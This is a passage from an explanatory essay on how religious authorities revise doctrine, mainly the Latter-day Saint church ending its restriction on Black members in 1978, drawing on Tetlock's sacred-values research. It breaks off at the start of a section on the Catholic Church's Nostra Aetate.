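# How religious authorities revise doctrine from within their own traditions

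## What does it mean for a religious authority to revise a doctrine?

A religious authority revises a doctrine when it changes a teaching it has presented as true and binding on its members. At the Second Vatican Council in 1965, Catholic bishops rejected the old charge that the Jews as a people are guilty of the death of Jesus. In 1978 The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church) ended a rule that had barred Black men from its priesthood and Black men and women from its temple rites. The Catholic Church also retreated from a ban on lending at interest, but so gradually over several centuries that no single date marks its end.

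A legislature can repeal a law simply because it no longer serves its purpose. Religious leaders are in a more awkward position because they or their predecessors have usually taught the old doctrine as the will of God or as a truth about God, and it is hard to see how either could change. How they resolve this difficulty depends on what sort of teaching they are changing, who has the authority to change it, and what reasons their members will accept.

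### Doctrine and policy

A doctrine is a teaching that a religious body presents as true and binding on its members. A policy is a rule of practice that the body believes it can change without altering what it teaches as true. For example, the resurrection of Jesus is a Catholic doctrine, while the rule that most Catholic priests may not marry is a policy. The Eastern churches in communion with Rome have long ordained married men.

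Pope Leo XIV spoke about both sorts of teaching within nine days in November 2026, and gave quite different kinds of reason for each. When reporters asked him about celibacy on 16 November, on the flight home from Peru, he declined to change the rule because a change would divide the church at a time when he wants to unite it (King, 2026, *Pope Leo won't change marriage rules for Catholic priests*). He left open a later change, saying, "It may be in the future that some things will change" (O'Connell, 2026, *Pope Leo says no changes on Latin Mass restrictions, married priests*). The bishops of the Amazon region, who asked in 2019 for permission to ordain married deacons, also gave a practical reason, which was that some of their communities wait years for a priest to return. They added that the nature of the priesthood does not require celibacy. Neither the Pope's argument nor the bishops'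 depends on showing that the church was ever mistaken about God.

On 25 November, Pope Leo XIV spoke about the church's tradition to the International Theological Commission, a panel of theologians that advises the Vatican's doctrinal office. In the address, *Membri della Commissione Teologica Internazionale* (2026), he used the church's teaching on war, slavery and the death penalty as examples. He argued that growth in the church's understanding involves no break in its teaching, but is "a development of the principles that animate it", as quoted in English in Catholic Culture's *Pope, in address to International Theological Commission, reflects on Apostolic Tradition, inculturation*. He also warned against treating that growth as a release from what the church has taught with authority.

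Catholics use the term "development of doctrine" for the idea that a teaching can grow, or leaders can restate it, and it remains the same teaching. In a reversal, the body teaches the contrary of what it taught before. It is debatable whether the Catholic record on slavery fits the pope's description, but that he felt the need to offer one shows why the line between doctrine and policy matters. Leaders can simply decide to drop a policy, but changing a doctrine also seems to require a justification, particularly an account of how the church could have taught the earlier version.

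The line between doctrine and policy is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Latter-day Saint leaders routinely revise their *General Handbook*, the manual for local clergy. The church's *The Latest Updates to the 'General Handbook'* (2025) lists changes such as clearer age requirements for youth activities, which clearly look like policy. Yet Samantha Worrall, writing for a Brigham Young University site that explains the faith, describes policy changes too as God's direction through revelation. In *Doctrine*, the Latter-day Saint scholars Sweat, MacKay and Dirkmaat sort their church's teachings into several types, including "policy doctrine" and "eternal doctrine". This ambiguity is useful to leaders, who can avoid having to justify a changed doctrine if they can persuade members that it was only ever a policy.

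### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Justification is hard partly because many doctrines protect a sacred value, one that people refuse to trade for money or convenience, or even to weigh against them. The idea owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people who defend such values behave less like economists than like theologians guarding a boundary. A sacred value need not be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality.

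Tetlock calls an exchange that sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as money, a taboo trade-off. A mild everyday example is a dinner guest who offers to pay a friend for the meal. The host would happily accept an invitation in return, but cash is an insult, even if it matches the cost of the food exactly, because it turns a friendship into a purchase. When someone has to choose between two conflicting sacred values, Tetlock calls it a tragic trade-off.

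Taking time over a decision can reduce people's outrage when the choice is between two lives, but increase it when the choice is between a life and money. In one experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In some versions, the alternative was to spend the $1,000,000 cost of the transplant on equipment and salaries. In others, it was to save a different child, since there was only one liver. The researchers also varied how long the director thought and what he chose, then measured participants' outrage on a scale from 1 to 7. When the choice was between two children, a director who agonised drew less outrage (3.18) than one who decided quickly (4.37). When it was between a child and money, the director who agonised drew more (4.48, compared with 3.23). Even a director who saved Johnny drew more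 outrage if he took his time (about 3.4) than if he decided at once (1.51).

A church might announce that it had weighed the benefits of an old doctrine against the harm to its membership, finances or public standing, and had found the harm greater. If believers reacted as the participants did, they would be offended that their leaders had weighed something sacred in this way, and a more thorough weighing would offend them more. Adding money to a political settlement can have a similar effect. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of a hypothetical deal over Iran's nuclear programme. Participants who held the programme sacred supported the deal less, and were angrier about it, when it included a payment of $40 billion.

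Attributing a doctrine to historical accident may be risky too. Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to consider what-ifs about the life of Jesus, for instance that he would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. Strongly fundamentalist Christians averaged 5.40 on outrage, compared with 3.31 when similar what-ifs concerned ordinary people. The finding is about the Gospel story and may not apply to later church rulings, but it suggests that some believers would not welcome the explanation that a teaching arose because of who happened to be in charge at the time.

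Sacred boundaries do move, though. Tetlock and colleagues note that between the Civil War and the First World War, Americans stopped accepting that a man could pay someone else to do his military service. They also report earlier work in which people softened their opposition to a market in organs once convinced that it would save lives and that the poor would get help buying organs and would not have to sell their own. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, concluded that people often go along with a breach of a sacred value when someone presents it as a routine choice or a tragic one. The tragic version looks more promising for a religious authority, because its leaders can say that fidelity to one sacred thing, such as the justice of God, obliged them to give up a teaching they had also held sacred.

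It is unclear how far these findings apply to churches. The participants judged fictional administrators and did not have to give up anything of their own. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that most of the evidence on sacred values comes from low-stakes settings, and that deference to these values must fall as the stakes rise because nobody can devote unlimited resources to every sacred cause. Members of a church under severe pressure might therefore be more willing to bargain than the experiments imply.

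Changing one's mind about a moral question hurts one's reputation, whatever the reasons. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies with 5,552 participants. According to a University of Utah release on the work, participants judged politicians who had taken either a moral or a pragmatic stand on the death penalty or same-sex marriage and then changed their position. Those who had taken a moral stand seemed more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support, even to participants who fully agreed with the new position. Politicians who cited a transforming personal experience or blamed outside circumstances seemed somewhat braver but no less hypocritical.

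Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that such studies leave out the details people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. The objection has some force for churches, which tend to supply many of those details, including years of study, prayer, votes and long documents. Unlike a politician who changes position, a pope or church president who revises a doctrine is also mostly contradicting predecessors who have died, rather than himself.

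### Who can decide

In the Catholic Church, the pope and the bishops have the power to settle doctrine through their teaching authority, called the magisterium. The bishops exercise this authority most solemnly in a general council, an assembly of bishops from around the world whose decisions need the pope's approval.

In The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the First Presidency (the church's president, whom members regard as a prophet, and his two counsellors) and the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles establish doctrine together, according to the church's *Approaching Latter-day Saint Doctrine*. The same document cautions that a single remark by one leader is often only a considered opinion, which allows the church to distance itself from a good deal of what past leaders said. Latter-day Saints also believe in continuing revelation, meaning that God still gives new instructions through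 the church's president, so the church's official account of its doctrine leaves room for its teachings to change.

Judaism and Islam have no equivalent of either arrangement. A rabbi respected for his learning answers a question of religious law, and his answer holds for the communities that accept his authority. A mufti, a Muslim jurist qualified to give opinions on religious law, issues a fatwa, and a believer who does not follow him may consult someone else. So Catholics and Latter-day Saints can often point to the day a teaching changed, while in Judaism and Islam a new ruling gains acceptance only as scholars and communities adopt it.

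### Accepted and rightful legitimacy

A change of doctrine can be legitimate in two senses. It has accepted legitimacy when members of the tradition regard it as valid and follow it, and rightful legitimacy when those entitled to make it did so for good reasons and in a proper way. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar distinction that political philosophers draw for states. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its people believe in it, whether because it is old, because they have faith in its rulers or because they trust its laws. Others call an authority legitimate only if it has the right to rule, and point out that a government can get its way without that right.

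The reform of the Catholic Mass in the 1960s shows the two coming apart. The bishops voted for reform in council and the pope approved it, so by the church's own rules the people who made the change were entitled to make it. Yet when Pope Francis tightened the restrictions on the older Latin Mass in 2021, he argued, as King recounts, that some of its supporters had used it to reject the council's reforms. Leo has kept those restrictions. The reform may have been entirely rightful, and it still lacks the acceptance of some of the faithful. (They would reply that it was never rightful, since entitlement is only one part of the matter and the reasons were bad.)

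For centuries most free Christians accepted church teaching that tolerated slavery, but their acceptance did not make the teaching right. The people it harmed most had no say in it. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby for the general point that institutions often lack legitimacy in the eyes of oppressed minorities, who correctly see that the order is unjust.

Religious leaders have to consider whether believers will accept a revision, even when they feel sure it is right. In an interview published in September 2025 and quoted in eNCA's *Pope Leo puts the brake on Church reforms*, Pope Leo said that attitudes would have to change before the church even thought about changing what it says on a given question. He thought the church was highly unlikely to change its doctrine on sexuality or marriage in the near future.

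The political theorist David Beetham offers a definition of legitimacy that falls between the two senses. He argues that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people under it, whether or not they approve. Applied to religion, this definition does not require an insider to do the justifying, since a well-read outsider could construct the same argument from the same scriptures. It still seems to favour change from within, because insiders know those beliefs best.

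### Three routes of change, and a question

The justifications that leaders give for a changed doctrine tend to take one of three routes:

- They can announce a new revelation, as the Latter-day Saint president did in 1978.
- They can return to older sources and argue that later teaching had strayed from them, as the bishops did in 1965 when they went back to the letters of the apostle Paul.
- They can adopt a narrower definition of what the tradition forbade, as Catholic theologians did with interest, so that the prohibition stands and covers less.

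All three avoid the language of costs and benefits, as Tetlock's work would lead one to expect. A sceptic will suspect that outside pressure caused the change in each case and that the theology came afterwards.

That suspicion bears on the main question of whether it matters that a change comes from an insider, meaning a person or body that the tradition recognises as able to speak for it or within it. Insiders may simply be better at winning acceptance. Or a change may be rightful partly because it comes from inside. In that case, an outside adviser who offers reasons or information about the tradition (increasingly, this may be an AI system) could have an excellent argument and still lack the standing to settle anything. The histories of 1965, 1978 and the ban on interest can help separate these possibilities if we ask who first argued for each change, who had the power to adopt it, and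 what the members did next.

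## How did the Latter-day Saints end their restriction on Black members in 1978?

The Latter-day Saint restriction on Black members lasted about 126 years. Church leaders taught that God required it. In June 1978 they announced that God had lifted it, but said almost nothing about why it had existed.

The rule affected ordinary members because the Latter-day Saint priesthood is a lay office that most active men hold. A man without it could not serve as a missionary or lead a congregation. The rule also barred Black members from temple rites such as the sealing, which members believe joins a married couple for eternity. Leaders taught that faithful Black members would eventually receive all these blessings, though usually in the next life or after everyone else.

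The fullest account of how the restriction ended is *Spencer W. Kimball and the Revelation on Priesthood* by Edward Kimball (2008), whose father, Spencer, was the church's president at the time. He drew on his father's journals, notes from council minutes and interviews with many of the people involved. He wrote as a believer and an admirer of his father, but he was also a law professor, and his footnotes include much evidence that fits poorly with the traditional story.

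### From Elijah Abel to a "direct commandment"

Joseph Smith, the church's founder, knew that at least one Black man held the priesthood and did not object. Elijah Abel became an elder in March 1836 and a seventy (a missionary office) that December. An apostle ordained a second man, Walker Lewis of Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1843 or 1844. Brigham Young, who led the church after Smith's death, still spoke approvingly of Lewis's service in 1847, according to the official page on race from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025).

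Within two years Young had changed his view. In February 1849 he said that God had cursed Cain's descendants with blackness and denied them the priesthood. This is the earliest known statement of the restriction by a church president. In 1852 he told the Utah territorial legislature that no man with one drop of Cain's blood could hold the priesthood, and added, "if no other Prophet ever spake it Before I will say it now". Young was claiming to speak as a prophet, while allowing that he might be the first to say it. His claim to prophetic authority helps explain why later presidents hesitated to overrule him.

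Later leaders kept the rule but changed the reason. Young relied on ancestry alone and took American slavery as proof of the curse. As the church came to stress that people answer only for their own sins, punishing someone for Cain's crime began to look unjust. Latter-day Saints believe that everyone lived as a spirit before birth, and in 1885 a writer in the church, B. H. Roberts, suggested that the spirits born into Cain's line had been less valiant in that earlier life. Others found support in the Book of Abraham, a Latter-day Saint scripture with a passage about a pharaoh whose lineage could not hold the priesthood. According to *Race, the Priesthood, and Temples*, neither Smith, who produced that book, nor Young ever used it to justify the restriction.

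Edward Kimball lists several large gaps in the scriptural case for the restriction. No verse says that Cain's mark passed to his descendants, or that his punishment had anything to do with the priesthood. The pharaoh may have lacked the right to the priesthood simply because he claimed it through his mother's line.

Memory of the early Black priests also faded. In 1879 Joseph F. Smith noted that Abel held two certificates of his office, one of them issued in Utah. But in 1908, as church president, he said that the church's founder, Joseph Smith, had declared Abel's ordination void. By the early twentieth century most members believed that the founder had started the restriction, and many concluded that no human being could change it.

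The First Presidency took that position when a Latter-day Saint challenged the restriction. In 1947 a mission president asked Lowry Nelson, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, whether missionaries in Cuba could avoid ordaining men with African ancestry. Nelson wrote to the First Presidency in dismay at the policy, and they replied that no church leader had ever questioned it. From 1949 they answered such inquiries with a standard statement, in which they said the restriction was not a policy but a "direct commandment from the Lord" and dated it to the church's founding. Edward Kimball writes that they went beyond the evidence on both points. Nelson published his criticism in *The Nation* in 1952.

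### Private doubts

Some apostles were less certain about the restriction than the statement suggested. The apostle Adam S. Bennion said in a 1954 talk that a committee of apostles had studied the restriction and found no clear basis for it in scripture, but thought members were not ready for a change. This account comes from the historian Leonard Arrington, who heard the talk, though another witness remembered the committee meeting a few years earlier. Newer archival work strengthens the evidence for the committee. According to Park's (2025) review, *The Long Road to the "Long-Promised Day"*, Matthew Harris's 2024 history *Second-Class Saints* documents a committee of apostles that formed in the early 1950s to consider whether they could rescind the rule.

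Church teachers raised doubts too. Harris described one exchange to the columnist Jana Riess in *The private LDS Church battles to lift the Black priesthood/temple ban*. In August 1954 the apostle Mark E. Petersen defended segregation before a private gathering of the church's religion teachers. One of them, Lowell Bennion, asked whether Black people could repent of whatever they had supposedly done before birth. If they could not, the restriction contradicted the basic church teaching that sinners can repent.

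Joseph Fielding Smith, an apostle and later church president, was the main defender of the premortal explanation and had popularised it in a 1931 book. In 1963 the writer Eugene England asked him whether a faithful member had to believe it, and Smith said yes. When England asked for the scripture, Smith reread the passages, thought for a while and changed his answer to no, because scripture did not definitely state it and he had received no revelation on the matter.

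Meanwhile David O. McKay, president from 1951 to 1970, narrowed the restriction. In 1954 he stopped requiring South African converts to trace every line of their ancestry out of Africa before ordination, partly because he feared the requirement would leave too few men to run the local church. In 1958 he allowed the ordination of Fijians, on the understanding that they were not related to Africans. From 1965 in Brazil, and soon elsewhere, leaders assumed that a convert qualified unless there was evidence of African ancestry. These changes were administrative, and no one announced a revelation to justify them. Catholic theologians narrowed their church's ban on charging interest in a similar way.

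Narrowing the restriction could not end it, because McKay still would not ordain a man known to have African ancestry. He told at least two people privately that the restriction was a policy and had never been a doctrine. Under the usual distinction between the two, he could have ended it himself. But McKay apparently meant only that no direct revelation had established it. He regarded the policy as inspired and thought God would have to end it. By several accounts, he prayed for permission to lift it and concluded that he had not received it.

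### Brown against Lee

Hugh B. Brown, McKay's counsellor from 1961, thought this was a mistake. He argued that if no revelation had created the restriction, church leaders could end it without one, as an administrative decision. Harold B. Lee, a senior apostle, was convinced that the restriction was fixed doctrine that only God could change.

Brown's argument looks strong. Neither side claimed to have a revelation that established the rule, and it is odd to require a higher authority to end a practice than anyone can show was used to begin it. Lee's side would reply that the absence of a record does not prove the absence of a revelation, and that every president since Young had upheld the rule. If one president could cancel, simply by deciding to, what his predecessors had presented as a divine command, members might reasonably wonder what else could be canceled.

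Agreement among the leaders mattered at least as much as the reasoning. Harris told Riess that the church's scripture requires consensus among its top fifteen leaders for an institutional revelation, and most of them were unwilling to cross Lee. Brown's grandson says that in 1969, while Lee was away, Brown persuaded the Twelve to change the rule administratively, and that Lee had the agreement withdrawn when he returned. Lee's son-in-law and biographer doubts there was ever such an agreement. The minutes that might settle the point are not available.

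Lee wanted a letter to local leaders that reaffirmed the restriction, and got one dated 15 December 1969. Brown signed it reluctantly, after insisting that it also support civil rights. According to Harris, Lee called Brown in, complained that he had been telling the press the rule would change, and told him to sign. About ten days after the letter's date, the *Salt Lake Tribune* quoted Brown as saying that the policy would change "in the not too distant future". McKay died in January 1970, and his successor left Brown out of the new First Presidency.

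Lee won, but the new letter left out two claims the First Presidency had made in 1949: that there was a curse on the seed of Cain, and that Black ordination had to wait until the rest of God's children had received their priesthood blessings. Its signatories still traced the restriction to Joseph Smith and to something before mortal life, but said that God had not made the reasons fully known and that continuing revelation could change the rule. Most leaders privately went on believing the old explanation.

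### Pressure from outside and from inside

By then the church was under heavy criticism. In 1963 the Utah chapter of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, threatened to picket a church conference, but dropped the plan when Brown said he would read a statement in favour of civil rights. That year a Nigerian newspaper condemned the church as racist, and Nigeria refused visas to the church's missionaries. Between 1968 and 1970, protesters staged at least a dozen demonstrations or violent acts at games played by the church-owned Brigham Young University (BYU). One spectator threw acid, and Stanford cut off athletic relations with BYU.

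The timing of the change makes it harder to credit the protests. Church leaders reaffirmed the restriction in response to the protests at their height, and ended it eight years later, when criticism was at its lowest for years. Spencer Kimball, as an apostle, thought that outside pressure made a revelation less likely. Chase Peterson, a Latter-day Saint administrator at Harvard, wrote to him in May 1978 to argue that the lull was an opportunity, and Kimball later called the letter very helpful. Leaders who think this way may find it easier to change a rule when nobody seems to be forcing them.

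The influence of lawsuits and government scrutiny is harder to judge. In 1974 the NAACP sued the Boy Scouts over a practice in Latter-day Saint troops that tied the senior boy's position to a priesthood office, and the church quickly dropped the practice. Around 1976 a Black lawyer in Costa Rica sued to remove the church's legal standing there. Park notes that Harris adds detail on federal investigations of BYU's practices and the church's tax exemption. Such pressure is less visible than a demonstration, so quiet campuses in 1978 do not prove that church leaders felt no outside pressure.

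Scholars in the church were undermining the belief that Joseph Smith had begun the restriction. In 1967 the sociologist Armand Mauss argued that the rule rested on tradition rather than scripture. A 1970 book by Steven Taggart proposed that it started in Missouri in the 1830s as a way to get along with slaveholders. Lester Bush, also a Latter-day Saint, answered Taggart in 1973 with a long article in *Dialogue*, an independent Mormon journal. He concluded that the earliest clear evidence of the restriction dated from Brigham Young's time. The rule's supposed origin with Smith had been a main reason for thinking that people could not change it. At least one apostle had a draft of Bush's article, and a church employee reported seeing another apostle, Bruce R. McConkie, reading the published version.

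The church's growth also made the restriction hard to keep. In 1961 its emissary to Nigeria returned with the names of 15,000 people who had accepted its teachings without baptism and were waiting for missionaries. Letters came year after year from people in Ghana in the same position. Congregations need priesthood holders to run them, so if the church sent missionaries and kept the rule, white foreigners would have to stay in charge indefinitely. In 1971 three Black members in Salt Lake City, Ruffin Bridgeforth, Darius Gray and Eugene Orr, asked for help, and the apostles set up the Genesis Group, a support organisation for Black members.

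The issue was even more urgent in Brazil, where many people had some African ancestry and few could document it. In 1975 Kimball announced a temple for São Paulo. Officials would certainly turn away some eligible members and admit some ineligible ones. Kimball later said that when he announced the temple, he was not thinking of changing the restriction and assumed the church would just have to inquire more carefully. The building was due to open in late 1978.

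Edward Kimball thinks it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed, but they seem to have had different effects. The civil rights movement made white members readier to accept a change, and Bush's article weakened the best argument against one. Events in Africa and Brazil gave leaders a practical reason to decide soon. It is also hard to separate outside influences from inside ones. Nelson was a member who took his case to a secular magazine, and the Nigerians were believers whom the church had not yet baptised.

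### March to June 1978

Kimball became president in December 1973, when Lee died unexpectedly. Joseph Fielding Smith had died the year before, so the strongest opponents of change were gone, and it was now Kimball's duty to ask God about it. He gave no public sign of wanting to ask. When a television interviewer asked him in March 1974 whether he expected the policy to change, he said no, but added that God would reveal any change that should come.

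Kimball was gathering opinions in private. In 1975 he sent his counsellors a collection of early leaders' statements on the restriction. In June 1977 he invited memos from at least three senior colleagues, and McConkie, until then among the most forceful defenders of the traditional view, wrote that scripture did not prevent a change. That autumn Kimball asked an economist, Jack Carlson, to outline what would happen if the church changed its policy. He worried about dissent among members in the American South, and even among the apostles.

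On 9 March 1978 the apostles agreed unanimously that any change would have to rest on a revelation that the president received and announced. This was Lee's rule, but Kimball, now the president, was seeking the revelation. He was going to the Salt Lake temple almost daily to pray, often at night and alone. On 23 March he told his counsellors his impression was that the restriction should be lifted. They promised to support him but saw no need to hurry, and the three agreed to talk to the apostles again.

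Kimball spent most of the next two months seeking unity among the apostles. He sensed resistance from some of them, who had spent their lives quoting earlier presidents as saying that the time had not come. He talked to them one by one, and on 20 April he asked them all to join in praying for an answer. On 25 May Petersen, the apostle who had defended segregation in 1954, drew his attention to an article, almost certainly Bush's, arguing that the restriction began with Young. (Petersen still disapproved of Bush, and in 1983 he asked Bush's local church leader to call him in.) On 30 May Kimball read his counsellors a handwritten draft that ended the restriction.

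The decisive meeting took place in the temple on Thursday 1 June. Ten of the twelve apostles were there, since Petersen was in South America and Delbert Stapley was in hospital. Kimball asked them to continue their fast through lunch. He described how his objections had faded and asked for their views. Eight volunteered theirs, Kimball called on the other two, and all ten were in favour. After about two hours of discussion, Kimball led a prayer in which he asked God to confirm the decision and promised to defend the old rule against the world if the answer was no. Those present said they felt an overwhelming spiritual confirmation, and several wept.

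Unanimous agreement was almost a requirement for the change. The apostle Boyd K. Packer said a few weeks later that Kimball would have postponed the decision if even one person had objected. On 8 June Kimball telephoned Petersen in Quito and the First Presidency visited Stapley in hospital, and both men agreed. On the morning of 9 June Kimball put the matter to the wider body of senior officials, the General Authorities, who also approved it without dissent. Marion G. Romney, one of Kimball's counsellors, then admitted that he had promised to support Kimball if an answer came but had not expected one. He said that, left to himself, he would have kept the policy whatever the opposition.

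Some leaders wanted to wait until the October conference to announce the change. McConkie argued for publishing at once, saying, "It will leak, and we have to beat Satan." He feared that something would happen in the meantime to make the church appear to be giving in to force. The First Presidency released the news that day, in a letter dated 8 June.

The letter, now scripture as The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Official Declaration 2* (1978), gives some grounds for the change: the church's growth in many nations, earlier presidents' promises that the restriction would end, and the faithfulness of those who had waited. Its signatories say that God "by revelation has confirmed that the long-promised day has come". They do not explain why the restriction existed, who began it or whether it had been right, and they do not mention Cain or life before birth. Nobody wrote down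 the revelation itself, and Scripture Central's *Official Declaration 2* describes the letter as the recognition of a revelation.

The First Presidency deliberately left the announcement unexplained, telling the General Authorities not to interpret it and the press office to offer no commentary. Kimball had weighed the drawbacks in private, as his question to Carlson shows, but the public heard only about the prayers. If Tetlock is right that people resent leaders who visibly calculate over sacred things, saying so little was prudent. It also meant that no one had to say whether earlier presidents had been mistaken.

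On 11 June, Joseph Freeman became the first Black man in Utah to receive the priesthood under the new rule. A church conference on 30 September voted unanimously to accept the revelation as the word and will of the Lord. Missionaries had reached Ghana and Nigeria by December, according to *Chapter 56* of a manual from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

### Did Kimball ask, or persuade?

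Harris tells the story differently. He had access to Kimball's complete, unredacted journals and to the private papers of several other leaders, according to Faith Matters' *Lifting the Ban*, which introduces an interview with him. He told Riess that by 1977 and 1978 Kimball was asking God to help his colleagues see the wisdom of lifting the restriction, not whether to lift it. Harris thinks the church has oversimplified the story by presenting the change as a command that arrived out of nowhere on 1 June, even though Kimball had gone to great lengths to convince the apostles.

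The two accounts are similar for the last ten weeks. Edward Kimball also says that the answer was clear to his father by late March. Francis Gibbons, the First Presidency's secretary, had the impression that Spencer Kimball already knew God's will and was working out how to get the whole leadership to support it. Edward Kimball's article includes most of what Harris describes as persuasion, but in more reverent language.

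Edward Kimball and Harris disagree about the earlier period. Edward describes his father, Spencer Kimball, as trying not to prejudge the answer and having to overcome his own upbringing. In October 1978, in remarks transcribed by the B. H. Roberts Foundation, a Salt Lake City research group, Spencer Kimball said he had told God, "we want only what is right", and had been prepared to defend the old rule until his death. Harris, however, counts him as a supporter of change in Brown's time. In 1963 Kimball complained to his son about members who tried to force the issue, and in December 1975 he told church leaders that a local official had made a mistake by promising a Black man the priesthood. Both are hard to reconcile with a settled wish to end the rule. But Kimball also told a colleague in about 1976 that he had been praying for fifteen years about giving the priesthood to all men, and loyalty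 to his predecessors would have kept him quiet whatever he hoped. Harris may well be right about 1977, but for the 1960s, Edward's picture of a torn and obedient man seems more likely.

All the accounts of the 1 June meeting agree that the men present felt a strong, shared conviction, but they differ on what else the men experienced. McConkie compared the experience to Pentecost, when, in the New Testament, the apostles heard a rushing wind and saw tongues of fire. Two weeks after the meeting, L. Tom Perry said he had felt something like the rushing of wind. Gordon B. Hinckley said ten years later that there had been no sound of wind and no fire, only a certainty in their minds. Park reports that Harris traces several embellished stories about the revelation to McConkie, whose superiors eventually reprimanded him. Kimball disliked the embellishments and told his son that he did not want people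 to imagine a personal visit from God.

Park calls Harris's book an immediate classic, but adds that it sometimes pits good characters against bad ones, and that white voices dominate because its sources come mainly from the institution and its elite critics. White voices also dominate Edward Kimball's article, which mostly shows Black members waiting patiently and then rejoicing. But in 1976 a significant minority of the Genesis Group signed a petition asking church president Spencer W. Kimball for a firm commitment on when Black men could be ordained, and the group split over it.

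### What the church has said since

The old explanations for the restriction persisted after it ended. McConkie soon told members to forget whatever he and earlier leaders had said that contradicted the new revelation, but his book *Mormon Doctrine*, which taught that Black people had been less valiant before birth, stayed on sale through the church's publisher until 2010, as Riess notes in Religion News Service's *Forty years on, most US Mormons still believe the racist priesthood/temple ban*. In 2012 a BYU professor told the *Washington Post* that Black people had not been ready for the priesthood before 1978. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints rejected his reasoning and said in *Race and the Church* that it is "not known precisely why, how or when" the restriction began. Riess objects that historians have traced the restriction's evolution in detail.

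In December 2013 the church published an essay called "Race and the Priesthood". According to MPR News' *Mormon church explains past ban on black priests* (2013), the church used it to disavow the theories that black skin is a sign of a curse or reflects actions in a premortal life, that mixed-race marriages are a sin, and that any race is inferior to another. LDS Living notes that the First Presidency and the Twelve approved the essays in this series, which gives the disavowal more authority than a press statement. The disavowal covers the explanations for the rule but leaves open whether God ever wanted the rule itself.

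The official page on race, which Church News' *Church announces new Gospel Library resources* (2025) reported in March 2025, is plainer about the history. It says that Brigham Young announced the restriction in 1852 and acknowledges that there is "no documented revelation" about its origin. It also says that later presidents kept the restriction because they felt they needed a revelation to end it. The church now concedes most of Brown's premise while defending Lee's conclusion. It no longer claims that the restriction was a "direct commandment," as the First Presidency did in 1949, but it hasn't said that the First Presidency was wrong. Dallin H. Oaks, now the church's president, counsels members not to speculate about the reasons for the restriction.

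Some Black members still want an apology. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Black Latter-day Saints still would like an apology, says LDS theologian* (2026), the writer James C. Jones discusses the restriction and his own encounters with discrimination in the church. He wrote an anti-racism curriculum that Deseret Book, the church's publisher, was due to publish but never did. Meanwhile, the church has partnered with the NAACP and is growing rapidly in Africa.

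### What members believe about the old rule

In 2016 Riess and the political scientist Benjamin Knoll asked Latter-day Saints whether the restriction had been "inspired of God and was God's will for the Church until 1978". Of current members, 37% said they knew this was true, 25.5% believed it was true, 17% thought it might be true, and 22% knew or believed it was false. Nearly two-thirds therefore thought the restriction had been God's will, although the church had disavowed the official explanations for it three years earlier.

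Their Next Mormons Survey polled 1,156 self-identified current members and 540 former members. It used an internet panel, supplemented by some telephone interviews, according to Deseret News' *We sent out 80,000 postcards to Latter-day Saints in the U.S.* Such panels recruit people who have agreed to take surveys, and the researchers relied on respondents to report their own religion. The results describe only American members. The question also presented only one view, which many respondents had learned at church, and this may have raised agreement somewhat.

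Riess was surprised that members of colour were more likely than white members to see the rule as God's will (70% compared with 61%). The figure for African Americans was 67%, but there were only 50 of them, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Even so, about four in five members of colour were at least a little troubled by the rule. Among former members, 83% did not think it was God's will, though the survey cannot show whether that belief contributed to their leaving or came afterwards.

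The B. H. Roberts Foundation's *2023 Current and Former Latter-day Saint Survey* (2024) covered 2,625 current members. The researchers sent nearly 80,000 postcards to households in counties where Latter-day Saints make up at least 15% of the population, recruited others through Facebook ads, and weighted the results to match national figures. They asked whether the restriction "was uninspired and was implemented and maintained primarily because of racism". Respondents split almost evenly among agreeing, disagreeing and doing neither.

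The difference between these results does not show that support for the old rule has fallen since 2016. Riess and Knoll asked people to affirm that God was behind the rule, while the foundation asked them to affirm that racism was, so any tendency to agree with survey statements would raise apparent support for the rule in the first survey and lower it in the second. The foundation's statement also combines two claims, and a member who thinks the rule was an honest mistake could not easily agree with it. The foundation's researchers warn that their advertisements, aimed at followers of things like Utah sports teams, probably missed members with no ties to the state, and that their results cannot show trends.

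Neither survey found a majority of current members willing to say that the restriction was wrong. A member who thinks that God imposed the rule and then lifted it can welcome the 1978 revelation without accusing any earlier prophet of error, and the announcement did not require members to choose between these beliefs.

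## How did the Catholic Church stop blaming the Jews for the death of Jesus?

The Catholic Church dropped the charge that the Jews as a people killed Christ in section 4 of *Nostra Aetate* ("In our time"), a short declaration on other religions that Pope Paul VI promulgated on 28 October 1965. The bishops could not announce a new revelation, as the Latter-day Saint president could to end the restriction on Black members, because the Catholic Church teaches that God's public revelation ended with the apostles. They had to find their reasons in existing sources, above all scripture. They also had to agree the wording by vote, in a council of more than 2,000 bishops, while the press, Arab governments and Jewish organisations followed the drafts.

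### The older teaching

Thomas Stransky, an American priest who worked on the declaration from the start, summarised the older tradition in the magazine America in 2005. According to that tradition, God was still punishing the Jewish people for rejecting and killing his Son. By this deicide, or killing of God, they had lost God's promises to them, which now belonged to the Catholic Church, a belief theologians call supersessionism. The Jews had to wander without a homeland, like Cain, and God preserved them to remind Catholics of their own blessings and to bring the Jews to convert. Brigham Young also used the story of Cain, in his case to explain why Black men could not be priests. In both churches, the story let believers see hardships they had imposed themselves as God's punishment.

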